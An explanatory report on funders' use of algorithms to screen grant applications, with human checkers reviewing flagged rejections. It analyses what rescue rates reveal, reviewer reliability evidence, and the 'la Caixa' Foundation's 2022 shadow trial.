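# Human review of algorithmic rejections in research funding: how often reviewers overturn them, what they miss, and how to test such schemes

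## How funders screen applications by algorithm and have people check the rejections

Research funders are the government agencies, charities and foundations that pay for research. At most of them, researchers submit applications, experts score them, and the applications with the best scores win grants. A few funders have begun to use an algorithm to screen applications before the experts score them. The algorithm flags applications that look unlikely to win, and people check each of these before the funder rejects it. This can save the experts a lot of reading with little harm to applicants if the people checking catch the algorithm's mistakes, but if they mostly accept its recommendations, the algorithm in effect determines which applications the experts consider.

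### From submission to award

Staff at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees British government research funding, first check that a grant applicant is eligible and that the form is complete. UKRI then asks academics who know the field to review the application, and each gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 6. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. Applications with a low average score are rejected, and the rest go to a panel. Panel members read several applications from the same call, see the reviewers' scores and comments, and give each application a preliminary score from 0 to 10. Some panels use these scores to reject more applications without discussion. The panel then meets, agrees a final score for each remaining application and ranks them, without knowing how many the budget will cover.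 Some funders also interview their finalists.

According to *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on funders' use of AI (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), evaluating applications is often the most resource-intensive part of a funder's work. Much of the burden comes from full peer review, in which several experts score each application in detail.

An automated screen runs between the eligibility check and full peer review. Software gives every application a probability or a score and flags those on the wrong side of a cut-off, recommending that the funder reject them. One or more people, called checkers, then look briefly at each flagged application. If they agree with the flag, the funder rejects the application. If they overturn it, which counts as a rescue, the application joins the others in full peer review. UKRI's ordinary filters also remove weak applications partway through,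 but they use scores that experts have already given, whereas an automated screen uses an estimate of those scores made before any expert has read the application.

### Why funders want a screen

The broadest recent figures on demand come from *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, by the Research on Research Institute, which studies research funding in partnership with funders. Across 12 funders in six countries, applications rose 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, so the 2025 total was about a third higher than the 2024 total. Growth varied widely, with applications up 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the analysis in *Nature*, think applicants' use of generative AI explains a significant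 part of the rise. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that they concede the link cannot yet be pinned down.

In Britain the squeeze began earlier. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants it funded halved. Together, these changes would cut an average applicant's chances to less than a third of what they had been.

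Academics are often reluctant to review grant applications, as Sandström and Thelwall (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, and Stafford (2026), in *Funder experimentation with AI*, lists finding enough good reviewers among funders' practical problems. UKRI acknowledges in *Demand management for funding applications* that demand for some calls can exceed the capacity to assess it. Reviewing also costs money, though how much is uncertain. Harrus (2020), in *Leveraging Machine Learning To Reduce Cost & Burden of Reviewing Research Proposals*, an early American case for machine triage, estimated the cost from experience because no federal agency had published the true figure. The estimate was $2,000 to $10,000 per proposal, or some $300 million a year at the National Science Foundation alone.

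In the *Nature* analysis, only 5 per cent of applications fell short of the quality threshold for further consideration in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2018, Times Higher Education reports. That complicates the case for screening, because a screen built to catch hopeless applications would find only about one in twenty. If a funder with a similar pool flagged a fifth or half of its applications, most of those flagged would have met the threshold but been unlikely to win. Harrus wanted software to remove only the poor or incomplete proposals that reviewers reject immediately and unanimously. The newer pressure comes from competent applications, which are much harder to sort.

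### Eligibility, fit and merit

What a screen tests determines how much its mistakes matter and how easy they are to spot. Formal eligibility checks apply rules, such as whether the applicant finished her doctorate in the right years, the budget is under the cap, and every document is included. Software has long done these checks, and in 2020 Harrus already described them as almost fully automated. Mistakes are easy to prove because anyone can compare the application with the rule.

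Whether an application fits the call depends on its subject and purpose. Deciding, for instance, whether a project on crop disease belongs in a competition about human health takes judgement, but of a narrow kind. Stafford lists automatic tagging of applications by topic among funders' uses of AI.

A merit screen predicts what expert reviewers would think of the proposed research, and there is no rule to check that prediction against. Expert judgment is also an unreliable standard. Across four UKRI calls, Thelwall and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for the same applications correlated at only 0.24 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was 0.38 for panel members, who could see the reviewers' scores and comments.

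Traditionally, a funder's staff handle administration and fellow researchers assess content. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that this division might still mark the limit of legitimate AI use. Software that checks eligibility is within that limit because the task is administrative, but software that screens for merit exceeds it by assessing content. Having people check the rejections is partly an attempt to bring the process back within the limit.

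### How the software arrives at a flag

A funder can build a merit screen by training a text classifier on applications from earlier rounds and the scores they received. Engineers adjust the model until it separates the failures from the successes as well as it can. The model then estimates the probability that a new application will fail. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds biomedical research, uses such models and retrains them every year.

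Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that a model trained on old projects will probably work poorly on radically new ideas or unusual combinations of disciplines, and that it can carry the biases of past decisions into new ones.

The alternative is a general large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, which needs no archive of past applications. The funder gives it the application text and the criteria and asks for a score. Thelwall and colleagues did this for 2,267 applications to two UKRI research councils, basing the model's instructions on the assessment criteria that UKRI publishes for applicants and reviewers. With their main model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, they requested each score ten times in varied wording and took the average. Averaging helps because the model's answers vary between requests. For example, four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which suggests that the application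 is slightly better than one that scores 4 every time.

Even the model's average scores are close together. In one engineering and physical sciences call, they had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29, while the human reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82. A pass mark of 4 would therefore reject many applications if applied to the human scores, but hardly any if applied to the model's, so Thelwall and colleagues used only the model's ranking of the applications.

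Someone still has to choose the cut-off when a funder uses a classifier or a language model. Flagging the bottom 5 per cent of applications will seldom catch one that would have won funding, but it will save little work. Flagging the bottom 40 per cent saves much more work but leaves the checkers with far more wrongly flagged applications to find.

### What can happen to an application

Whether a screen has treated an application well depends on whether the software flagged it and whether full peer review would have funded it. The table shows each combination and splits the flagged applications by what the checkers decide.

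| | Full peer review would fund it | Full peer review would turn it down |
|---|---|---|
| **No flag** | Wins in the normal way | Loses in the normal way; no time saved |
| **Flag, then rescue** | The checkers save a winner | Needless rescue, if it falls early |
| **Flag, then confirmed rejection** | Wrongful rejection | Correct rejection; reviewers' time saved |

A confirmed rejection is a flagged application that the checkers agree to reject. It is a wrongful rejection if the application would have won funding in full peer review or, on a looser standard, would at least have been shortlisted for the panel or interview. The looser standard gives a higher count, because more applications are shortlisted than funded. A needless rescue is a rescued application that is then rejected in full peer review before the shortlist. A rescued application that reaches the shortlist but does not win funding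 is not a needless rescue, because the checkers were right that it deserved a proper reading.

A rejection is "wrongful" here if full peer review would have decided differently. Reviewers agree only weakly, so another set of reviewers might have turned the same application down.

In an invented example, a funder receives 600 applications and has money for 30. The algorithm flags 100 for rejection, including three that would have won funding. The checkers rescue 15 of the 100, including two of those three. The rescue rate, the number of rescues divided by the number of flags, is 15 per cent. Of the other 13 rescued applications, ten are needless rescues because they are eliminated in the first round of reviewer scores, and three reach the panel but don't win. The 85 confirmed rejections include one wrongful rejection, of an application that would have won. Recall, the share of eventual winners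 that a screen lets through, would be 90 per cent (27 out of 30) for the algorithm alone and is about 97 per cent (29 out of 30) with the checkers.

In an ordinary year the funder would know most of these figures but not the last few. It would still award 30 grants, with the thirtieth going to a runner-up, but it would not know that it had rejected an application that full peer review would have funded. To find out, it would have to send the flagged applications through full peer review anyway. This happens in a shadow trial, where the algorithm and the checkers run alongside the normal process without affecting its outcome.

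### Why checkers see only the flagged applications

Funders usually ask checkers to look only at flagged applications. This is partly because a weak application that the algorithm misses still goes to full peer review, where experts mark it down and only their time is lost. An application flagged by mistake would be rejected without peer review if nobody checked it.

Checking only the flagged applications also saves work. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that at "la Caixa", full peer review takes three experts per application and a check takes two people. With those numbers, checking the 100 flagged applications in the invented example takes 200 short readings, and the 85 confirmed rejections save 255 full reviews. Checking all 600 would make the scheme pointless, because it would take 1,200 short readings to save at most a few more reviews.

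Under this design, checkers can return applications to the competition but cannot remove weak ones that the software missed, so every disagreement with the software adds to the reviewers' workload. Checkers also know the algorithm's recommendation before they start reading, because they receive only flagged applications. This makes the check vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to go along with a machine's recommendation. A funder could hide the recommendation by mixing in some unflagged applications, but this would create extra work.

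### How rare merit screening is

Newman-Griffis and colleagues found that documented uses of AI in choosing projects were mostly limited to preparing and supporting peer review, by matching reviewers to applications, spotting similar applications and checking eligibility. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, uses software to compare the titles and abstracts of applications with those of reviewers' publications and propose matches, which its staff then check. In tests with the best text model, the software's top five suggestions overlapped with the staff's own choices at a rate of 92 per cent in the life sciences but only 68 per cent in the social sciences and humanities. Poor matches are a problem for the funder because they give applications to poorly suited reviewers, but an application wrongly flagged as weak gets no full review unless someone overturns the flag.

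Many funders do not allow AI to screen applications for merit. DORA, which campaigns for better research assessment, brought together more than 40 representatives, mainly of funders, in March 2026. Its *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) reports that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it for administrative matching. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids its reviewers to take any assessment of merit from an AI system, even one running privately on their own computer.

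Only two cases of merit screening on live applications are well known. Since 2023, "la Caixa" has screened applications by algorithm and had people check the rejections. In the other case, a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, AI removed half the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

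UKRI's own programme is more cautious than that call. Its *Data for Metascience Successful Projects* (2025) lists a project by Thelwall and others on language models for desk rejection, meaning rejection without outside review. Under its plans for October 2026 onwards, UKRI will begin AI-assisted assessment with a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

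UKRI is also testing desk rejection without an algorithm. In the trial, described in *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment* (2026), staff score incoming applications, and researchers compare those scores with the external reviewers' to see whether staff can spot the unfundable ones. The staff scores do not affect who gets funded. The results should provide a measure of how well people do the same job unaided, which the debate about algorithms has lacked.

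## What a rescue rate measures and what it leaves out

Any funder that runs an automated screen can easily work out its rescue rate, but the rate alone is not enough to judge the algorithm or its checkers. A high rate may be due to careful checkers or a bad algorithm, and a low rate may be due to a good algorithm or checkers who accept every rejection. The funder also cannot tell from the rate how many good applications it has lost.

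### Three quantities in one number

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications, of which 50 are worth funding, meaning that full peer review would fund them. The algorithm flags 200, including four of the 50. (A random 200 would include ten on average, so the algorithm has some skill.) The checkers rescue 70 of the 200, a rescue rate of 35 per cent. That rate doesn't show how many of the four are among the 70, which is what matters to good applicants. It would be 35 per cent whether the checkers rescued all four or none.

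| Worth funding, among the 70 rescues | Wrongful rejections (would have won funding) | Recall | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 35% |
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 35% |
| 0 | 4 | 92% | 35% |
| 1.4 (average if checkers pick at random) | 2.6 | 94.8% | 35% |

Checkers who rescued 70 flagged applications at random would save 1.4 of the four on average, since each flagged application would have a 35 per cent chance of being picked. They would save at least three about one time in eight. So even if a funder could know that its checkers had saved three of the four, it would have only modest evidence of skill.

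A short formula shows why the rate is so uninformative. Let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong flags that the checkers overturn, and *f* the share of correct flags that they overturn anyway. Then:

rescue rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example *e* is only 4 out of 200, or 2 per cent, so almost the whole rescue rate comes from *f*, the checkers' doubts about flags that were right. If *f* stayed the same, checkers who went from catching none of the wrong flags to catching all of them would raise the rescue rate by only two percentage points. The rescue rate can therefore be 35 per cent even when the algorithm is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, as it was here.

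The rescue rate therefore combines the algorithm's errors (*e*) with how well checkers can tell wrong flags from right ones and how ready they are to doubt the algorithm. Their skill determines the gap between *h* and *f*, while their readiness to doubt moves both up or down together. For example, suppose a checker's impressions of good and weak applications each follow a bell curve, with the average for good ones one standard deviation higher. If she is strict and rescues only 10 per cent of the weak applications, she will rescue 39 per cent of the good ones. If she relaxes and rescues 34 per cent of the weak ones, she will rescue 72 per cent of the good ones. Her overall rescue rate rises from 11 to 35 per cent, although her ability to judge an application hasn't changed.

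Low rates are just as ambiguous. Checkers who rescue six of the 200, a rate of 3 per cent, may have found all four good applications and made only two needless rescues, or they may have barely looked at the applications.

### What a second checker adds

The rescue rate also depends on how a funder combines its checkers' opinions. With two checkers per application, as at "la Caixa", a funder needs a rule for when they disagree. If either checker can rescue an application alone, the funder rejects it only when both accept the flag. Suppose each checker doubts 20 per cent of flags, at random and independently of the other. Both accept a flag in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases, so the pair rescues the other 36 per cent. Out of 200 flagged applications, that is 72 rescues, almost the same number as in the example, even though neither checker has any skill. If the funder required both to agree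 on a rescue, the same pair would rescue 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent.

When checkers do have some skill, the choice of rule trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose each of two checkers catches half of the wrong flags and wrongly doubts 20 per cent of the right ones. Letting either of them rescue an application would catch 75 per cent of the wrong flags and overturn 36 per cent of the right ones. Requiring both to agree would catch 25 per cent and overturn 4 per cent. A funder that worries more about losing good applications than about extra reading has good reason to let either checker rescue an application, but its rescue rate then can't be compared with that of a funder using a different rule.

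These calculations assume that the checkers doubt flags independently. If they tend to doubt the same ones, the rate for the pair falls between 20 and 36 per cent. A funder can measure this overlap by recording each checker's decision separately. Two people doubting at random would both doubt about eight of the 200 flags. If they both doubt 25, they are responding to something in the applications, though that could as easily be a shared prejudice as merit.

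### The outcomes nobody sees

A funder can't directly count wrongful rejections in live use, because the decision being tested also determines which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers who study algorithmic decisions call this the problem of selective labels.

In the example, the funder learns what happened to the 800 applications without a flag and to the 70 rescues, but nothing about the 130 confirmed rejections. If one rescued application wins funding, the funder can't tell from its records whether the checkers found the only good application that the algorithm flagged or one of four.

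The rescued applications do allow a rough estimate of how many winners were lost. If the checkers chose no better than chance, winners would be as common among the confirmed rejections as among the rescues, so one winner in 70 rescues would suggest about two in 130 confirmed rejections. If the checkers had some skill, there should be fewer. The success rate of rescued applications is therefore a rough upper limit on the rate among confirmed rejections, provided the checkers did no worse than chance. This limit is unreliable when the numbers are this small. With no winners among the 70 rescues, the method would estimate no losses, even if the funder had lost all four winners.

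In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues could count the losses directly because they ran their software on 959 Indian proposals that a committee had already ruled on.

Missing outcomes can also distort the algorithm. A funder that retrains its model every year has no reviewers' scores for the applications it screened out the year before. If it leaves them out, the model is trained on a pool missing many of the weaker applications. If it enters them as failures, the model learns to repeat its earlier decisions, including the wrong ones. The funder can address both problems by sending at least some confirmed rejections through full peer review, either in a shadow trial or as a random sample during live use.

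### When a trial finds no mistakes

Suppose a funder does this for all 130 confirmed rejections and finds that none would have won. The true error rate could still be above zero. If a fraction *r* of confirmed rejections is wrongful in the long run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *r* gives an upper 95 per cent limit on the error rate of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

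The limit is 2.3 per cent for 130 cases, about 10 per cent for 30, and 1 per cent for 300. A single error in the trial would raise it to about 4.7/*n*.

In a round of this size, a rate of 2.3 per cent means three wrongful rejections, or 6 per cent of the 50 applications worth funding. The trial that found no wrongful rejections therefore cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, a scheme that loses one good application in seventeen. Errors will always look rarer as a share of confirmed rejections than as a share of applications worth funding, because confirmed rejections are numerous and mostly weak.

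The rule applies only to cases whose outcomes are known. A funder that has screened out 2,000 applications over five years without a complaint has an *n* of zero. The cases must also resemble those the funder wants to draw conclusions about, so a new subject area or a substantially different model weakens the old evidence.

### How far reviewers agree about the same application

So far "worth funding" has meant that full peer review would fund the application, which assumes that review would reach the same decision every time. The best-known evidence against this assumption is *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which replicated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In the study, 43 reviewers scored and critiqued a set of 25 real applications.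 There was no agreement among reviewers of the same application, in either their scores or their written comments. Reviewers also disagreed about how many strengths and weaknesses should correspond to a given score.

Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a single reviewer it equals the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same applications. In Pier and colleagues' data, it was 0, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14.

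The choice of applications explains much of that result. All of them had won NIH funding, some at the first attempt and others after revision, according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of the study. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that low agreement should be expected in such a narrow group. Similarly, two people estimating heights by eye will agree much less about a basketball team than about a crowd in the street.

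Erosheva and colleagues randomly sampled 2,076 NIH applications from across the whole range of quality. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, which is good by a common rule of thumb. The estimate dropped to zero when they kept only the best-rated applications and these made up less than about 70 per cent of the total. They also point out that with only two or three reviewers per application, the standard statistical method can return zero when the true reliability is somewhat higher.

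A larger study of successful applicants' proposals found that reviewers did agree, but only weakly. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, used 48 applications that NIH had eventually funded, half of them in the original version that NIH had rejected. With 412 scientists taking part, each application had about 26 reviewers. They estimate that the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. This pool also lacked hopeless applications, so the estimates probably understate how well reviewers agree across a full competition.

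The most extensive recent evidence comes from Norway, where Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected almost 135,000 reviews from four funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of an application's average score from 0.50 to 0.65. Thelwall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between British reviewers, which is in the middle of the Norwegian range for single reviews. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

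Training reviewers who are consistently harsh or lenient would not help much, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15 per cent of the average. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may notice more of the issues on which informed people legitimately differ. In their view, some disagreement is useful, but it becomes a problem when choosing different reviewers would probably reverse the funding decision.

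This limits what we can expect of the checkers. If two people read flagged applications as carefully as the Norwegian reviewers read theirs, their joint judgement would have a reliability of between 0.31 and 0.45, according to the standard formula for averaging. Checkers take only a brief look, so their reliability is probably lower.

### Agreement at the bottom of the pile

Screens target weak applications, where the evidence on reviewer agreement is more encouraging. Gallo and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, measured how often two reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. Pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications and only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. But the poorer group covered three quarters of the scoring scale, so two reviewers could give very different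 scores and still both reject an application. The average gap between their scores was larger for the poorer applications.

That fits what Erosheva and colleagues found when they looked at only the worst-rated applications. Reliability was zero or close to it whenever they kept less than the bottom 45 per cent. Reviewers can tell weak applications from strong ones, but they can't reliably rank the weak ones. Checkers only have to notice a strong application that has ended up among weak ones by mistake, which ought to be easier than ranking.

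In *Menage a Quoi?*, Snell (2015) estimated how much an application's success depends on luck. Three separate groups of three reviewers scored each of 100 applications in a Canadian fellowship competition. Snell simulated 10,000 competitions by drawing reviewers' scores at random from the nine available for each application. Chance mattered most for applications in the middle of the ranking. In an example with five reviewers and a 5 per cent success rate, applications in the bottom 75 per cent had at most about a 5 per cent chance of winning. Snell concludes that funders could safely reject many applications after a first round of scoring.

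The result supports early rejection in principle, but it doesn't directly apply to an algorithm, which has to identify the lowest-ranking applications before any expert has read them. Snell ranked the applications by the average of nine human scores, then tested that ranking by resampling the same nine scores, which makes the ranking look more stable than it would with new reviewers.

### What noise does to the word "wrongful"

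Full peer review also makes many mistakes. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, estimated how many by treating each score as an application's true quality plus random error. In the NIH data they used, reliability was 0.34 per reviewer, each application had nearly three reviewers on average, and 18 per cent of applications were funded. They estimated that about 40 per cent of the funded applications were not in the true top 18 per cent, and that 8.7 per cent of the rejected ones were. In a competition with 1,000 applications and 180 grants, about 71 grants would go to the wrong applications. They regard these as minimum figures because they assume that reviewers on average measure the right thing. They also caution that agencies don't decide on scores alone, and that most of the errors involve applications close to the cut-off.

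A wrongful rejection in a shadow trial is therefore a disagreement with one particular set of reviewers. How much this matters depends on whether other reviewers would pick the same winners. In the example, the four might be outstanding applications that any panel would fund, and good checkers could then save them all. At the other extreme, each of the 200 flagged applications might have the same 2 per cent chance of winning, depending on which reviewers it drew. A trial would still find about four winners, and a repeat with new reviewers would also find about four, but mostly different ones. No checker could do better than chance at picking them out. A funder would have to put the flagged applications through full peer review twice to tell these cases apart.

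Judging applications by the research they produced would avoid relying on reviewers' opinions, but Thelwall and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to good ideas that failed for reasons outside the researchers' control. It also would not work for assessing a screen, because the projects a funder rejected may never have happened.

Loosening the definition of error from "would have won" to "would have been shortlisted" helps more. In the comparisons by Bartoš and Martinková, the share of mistaken selections depended mainly on the proportion of applications a funder selects. It was 75 per cent when the funder selected 5 per cent of applications using two reviewers who barely agreed, and 18 per cent when it selected about half using four reviewers who agreed more. Since a shortlist is longer than the list of winners, the looser definition should be a steadier test of a rejection. It also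 gives a trial more cases to count.

Peer review is noisy, so a screen shouldn't be expected to be perfect. It is fairer to compare it with a second group of experts, by estimating how many of the eventual winners they would have put in the bottom fifth. But an algorithm's errors may be more likely to recur for the same applicant. Someone who was unlucky with her reviewers can reapply next year and will probably draw different ones, whereas an algorithm that always marks down a feature of her application, such as an unusual combination of disciplines, may well do so again in next year's version.

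## A trial run beside normal review: the "la Caixa" Foundation in 2022

To count the good applications that a screen wrongly rejects, a funder has to send the rejected ones through full peer review. The "la Caixa" Foundation did this in 2022, when it ran an algorithm and checkers alongside its normal selection process. This trial appears to be the only published one that shows both the checkers' and full review's decisions on the same applications. The checkers overruled the algorithm on about a quarter of the applications it flagged for rejection, and none of those reached an interview. One flagged application won a grant, although both of its checkers had agreed to reject it.

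### The programme

The foundation tried the screen on CaixaResearch Health, its main competition for biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. A single organisation can win up to €500,000 over three years, and a consortium up to €1 million. The competition usually received 500 to 700 applications a year, according to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). The success rate had only recently risen above 5 per cent, reaching 6.7 per cent in 2023. By 2026, applications had risen to 800, according to CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* for that year.

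Experts review the applications remotely and score each one from 1 to 8, based on the project's quality, methods and potential impact and the team's abilities. The applicants with the best scores in each of five subject areas make the shortlist for an interview, where a panel picks the winners. In 2022, 188 reviewers assessed 546 applications, with at least three reviewers for each. The foundation interviewed the top 16 in each area, 80 in all, and funded 33, according to CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* for 2022.

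The foundation already used software to match applications to reviewers. This worked well enough that the foundation started piloting the screen in 2021, its staff member Carla Carbonell said in a talk reported by Impact Europe, a network of social investors and foundations. The foundation pays its reviewers, but Newman-Griffis and colleagues write that it mainly wanted to reduce their workload, not to save money. Most applications were very strong, and it seemed a waste to recruit three experts for the few that were easy to turn down.

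Before the trial, the team searched past evaluations for signs that reviewers had favoured applicants by, for example, gender or region, and found no evidence of systematic bias. They also considered a screen for the foundation's innovation programme, but the programme had too few past applications to train a model on, and their structure and the judging criteria had varied too much.

### How three models produce a flag

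The screen uses three language models that other researchers had already trained on biomedical text: BioLinkBERT, BioELECTRA and a variant of BioLinkBERT with adapters, small added layers that engineers can train without changing the rest of the model. The foundation and its technical contractor, IThinkUPC, trained each model further on the full scientific text of applications from previous rounds and the reviewers' scores for them.

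The engineers sort past applications into three classes by score, and each model learns to assign a new application to one of them. In the 2023 version, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54, the intermediate class scores from 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class anything higher. The screen flags an application only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Otherwise, the application goes straight to full peer review.

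The intermediate class is only 0.65 points wide on a scale that runs from 1 to 8. If one of three reviewers scores an application two points higher, its average rises by 0.67, enough to move it from just inside the bottom class to the top one. In 2022, reviewers' scores differed by more than 2.5 points on ten applications that still had a chance of an interview, so the foundation sent them to a fourth reviewer. Some of the applications used to train the models as examples of weak work must be in the bottom class because of the reviewers they happened to get.

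The models also lack some of the information reviewers use to score applications. To protect privacy and avoid bias, the foundation leaves personal data and the section on the team's research background out of the models' input, but reviewers take the team's abilities into account. A model therefore cannot identify an application that scored well mainly because reviewers trusted the team.

Requiring all three models to agree should reduce the number of wrong flags, but by less than if the models were independent. Two are versions of the same model, and all three learn from the same applications and scores. If unfamiliar vocabulary makes one model underrate a project, the others may well underrate it too.

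The foundation planned to retrain the models each year, adding data from the latest round and slightly adjusting the score thresholds. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to rely on human experts to curate the data. They also expect to put applications the screen removed in the bottom class, since they regard them as representative of it. Classifying them this way risks training the models to repeat their own mistakes.

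### What the checkers are there to do

Two checkers, whom the foundation calls eligibility reviewers, look at each flagged application. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, it goes to full peer review. The foundation chose this rule because wrongly rejecting an application harms the programme more than sending one to peer review needlessly. It also needs humans in the process because European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

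The checkers have all served on the programme's selection committees and know what kind of project it usually funds. That should help them spot a strong conventional application that the models have misjudged. Their experience may be less useful for spotting a strong unconventional one, because the models' training also favours what has scored well before.

The engineers have tried to show checkers which parts of an application count against it. They run the models on each section alone, and then on the full text with one section removed. A spider chart shows the results as "quality scores", which are estimated probabilities that the application does not belong in the bottom class. In one published example, removing the section on ethical and social issues raised the score. A checker could tell from the chart that this section lowered the score, but not whether anything was wrong with it,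 or what. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider this lack of explanation the system's major limitation. The engineers were still working on the analysis when the checkers met to discuss the 2022 trial, so the checkers probably made their decisions without it.

### The results

All 546 applications went through the normal process in 2022, while the models and the checkers assessed them separately. All three models put the same 116 applications (21 per cent) in the bottom class. At least two models did so for 160 applications, and at least one for 216.

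On average, each model put 164 applications, or 30 per cent, in the bottom class. If their choices had been unrelated, all three would have agreed on only about 15 of these applications. They agreed on 116. Much of that agreement is presumably because the applications were weak, but the figures don't show how much comes from blind spots the models share.

The checkers read all 216 applications that at least one model had put in the bottom class, plus 13 that none had, and rescued 30. The rescue rate is not entirely clear, because it depends on which applications the 30 came from. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues' wording suggests they could have come from any of the 229, which would make the rate 13 per cent. But in their diagram of the process, they subtract 116 flagged applications from 546 and add back the 30, leaving 460 for full peer review. That makes the rate 30 out of 116, or 26 per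 cent. Newman-Griffis and colleagues count 86 rejected applications in the pilot, which fits the diagram, since 116 minus 30 is 86. If some of the 30 came from outside the 116, the true rate was lower than 26 per cent.

Either checker could rescue an application alone, so each must have accepted most flags. If both doubted flags equally often and independently, and at least one of them doubted 26 per cent, then each doubted about 14 per cent.

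After the round, the foundation compared these decisions with the results of the normal process. None of the 30 rescued applications had reached an interview, so every rescue was needless. One of the 86 confirmed rejections had won a grant. The table uses the diagram's figures to compare the scheme with the algorithm alone and with a screen that flags 116 applications at random.

| | Sent to full peer review | Winners kept, out of 33 | Recall | Full reviews, at three each |
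|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 546 | 33 | 100% | 1,638 |
| Random flags, no checkers | 430 | 26 on average | 79% | 1,290 |
| Algorithm alone | 430 | 32 | 97% | 1,290 |
| Algorithm and checkers | 460 | 32 | 97% | 1,380 |

The algorithm did far better than chance. A random selection of 116 applications would have included seven winners on average, and would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of including one or none. The checkers sent 30 applications back for about 90 extra reviews, but recall stayed at 97 per cent.

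In a live round, the foundation would have seen that none of the 30 applications the checkers rescued reached an interview, and it would probably have concluded that the checkers were too lenient. It would have had no record of the winning application they lost by being too strict, which was their only known mistake on a flagged application.

### The two winners that the checkers rejected

The checkers also rejected a second application that went on to win one of the 33 grants. It was one of the 13 applications that no model had put in the bottom class. In live use it would have gone straight to full peer review, so it doesn't count as a wrongful rejection by the scheme. It is still evidence about the checkers, because two people read each application and neither had enough doubt to save it.

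According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, both projects were described very differently from those that normally succeed in the programme. The remote reviewers were also divided over the flagged project, because some thought its impact would be too local. They still ranked it high enough for an interview, and the panel funded it.

The checkers may have made these mistakes because they deferred to the algorithm. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest this for the flagged winner, and some checkers worried afterwards that knowing about the flags had influenced them. Another possible explanation is that the checkers shared the algorithm's bias towards familiar projects. A human check works best when people make different mistakes from the software, but the foundation had trained the models on its past scores and picked the checkers for their experience of its past decisions.

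The unflagged winner could have helped to decide between these explanations, since the checkers had no flag to defer to. But 94 per cent of the pile came from the models' bottom class, so they may well have assumed that this application did too, even though they knew that a few were unflagged. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues don't report how many of the other 12 unflagged applications the checkers rejected. If they rejected nearly all of them, they were probably treating everything in the pile as weak. If they rejected only the unusual one, a shared preference looks more likely.

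At a workshop after the round, the foundation told the checkers that the models have no criteria of their own and only detect statistical similarities to past applications. It warned that the models might flag a project for being too innovative, and that it was the checkers' job to recognise the value of such projects. The checkers replied that their guidelines should strongly emphasise this. That suggests the trial guidelines did not, in which case the result may understate what well-briefed checkers can do.

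### How much two missed winners can show

The trial is much better evidence about the algorithm than about the checkers. The algorithm flagged one of the 33 winners, which left the checkers only one to find, and they missed it. If they had picked their 30 rescues at random from the 116 flagged proposals, they would have missed it 74 per cent of the time, so the miss is very weak evidence about their skill.

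If the unflagged winner is counted too, the checkers missed two good applications out of two. Checkers who catch half of good applications would miss both a quarter of the time, and checkers who catch three in four would miss both about 6 per cent of the time. The result therefore rules out little except checkers who almost never miss.

The 30 needless rescues don't prove that the checkers lacked judgement either. If only one application in the flagged pile was good enough for an interview, even perfect checkers could have made only one successful rescue. The needless ones resulted from a rule that checkers should act on any reasonable doubt.

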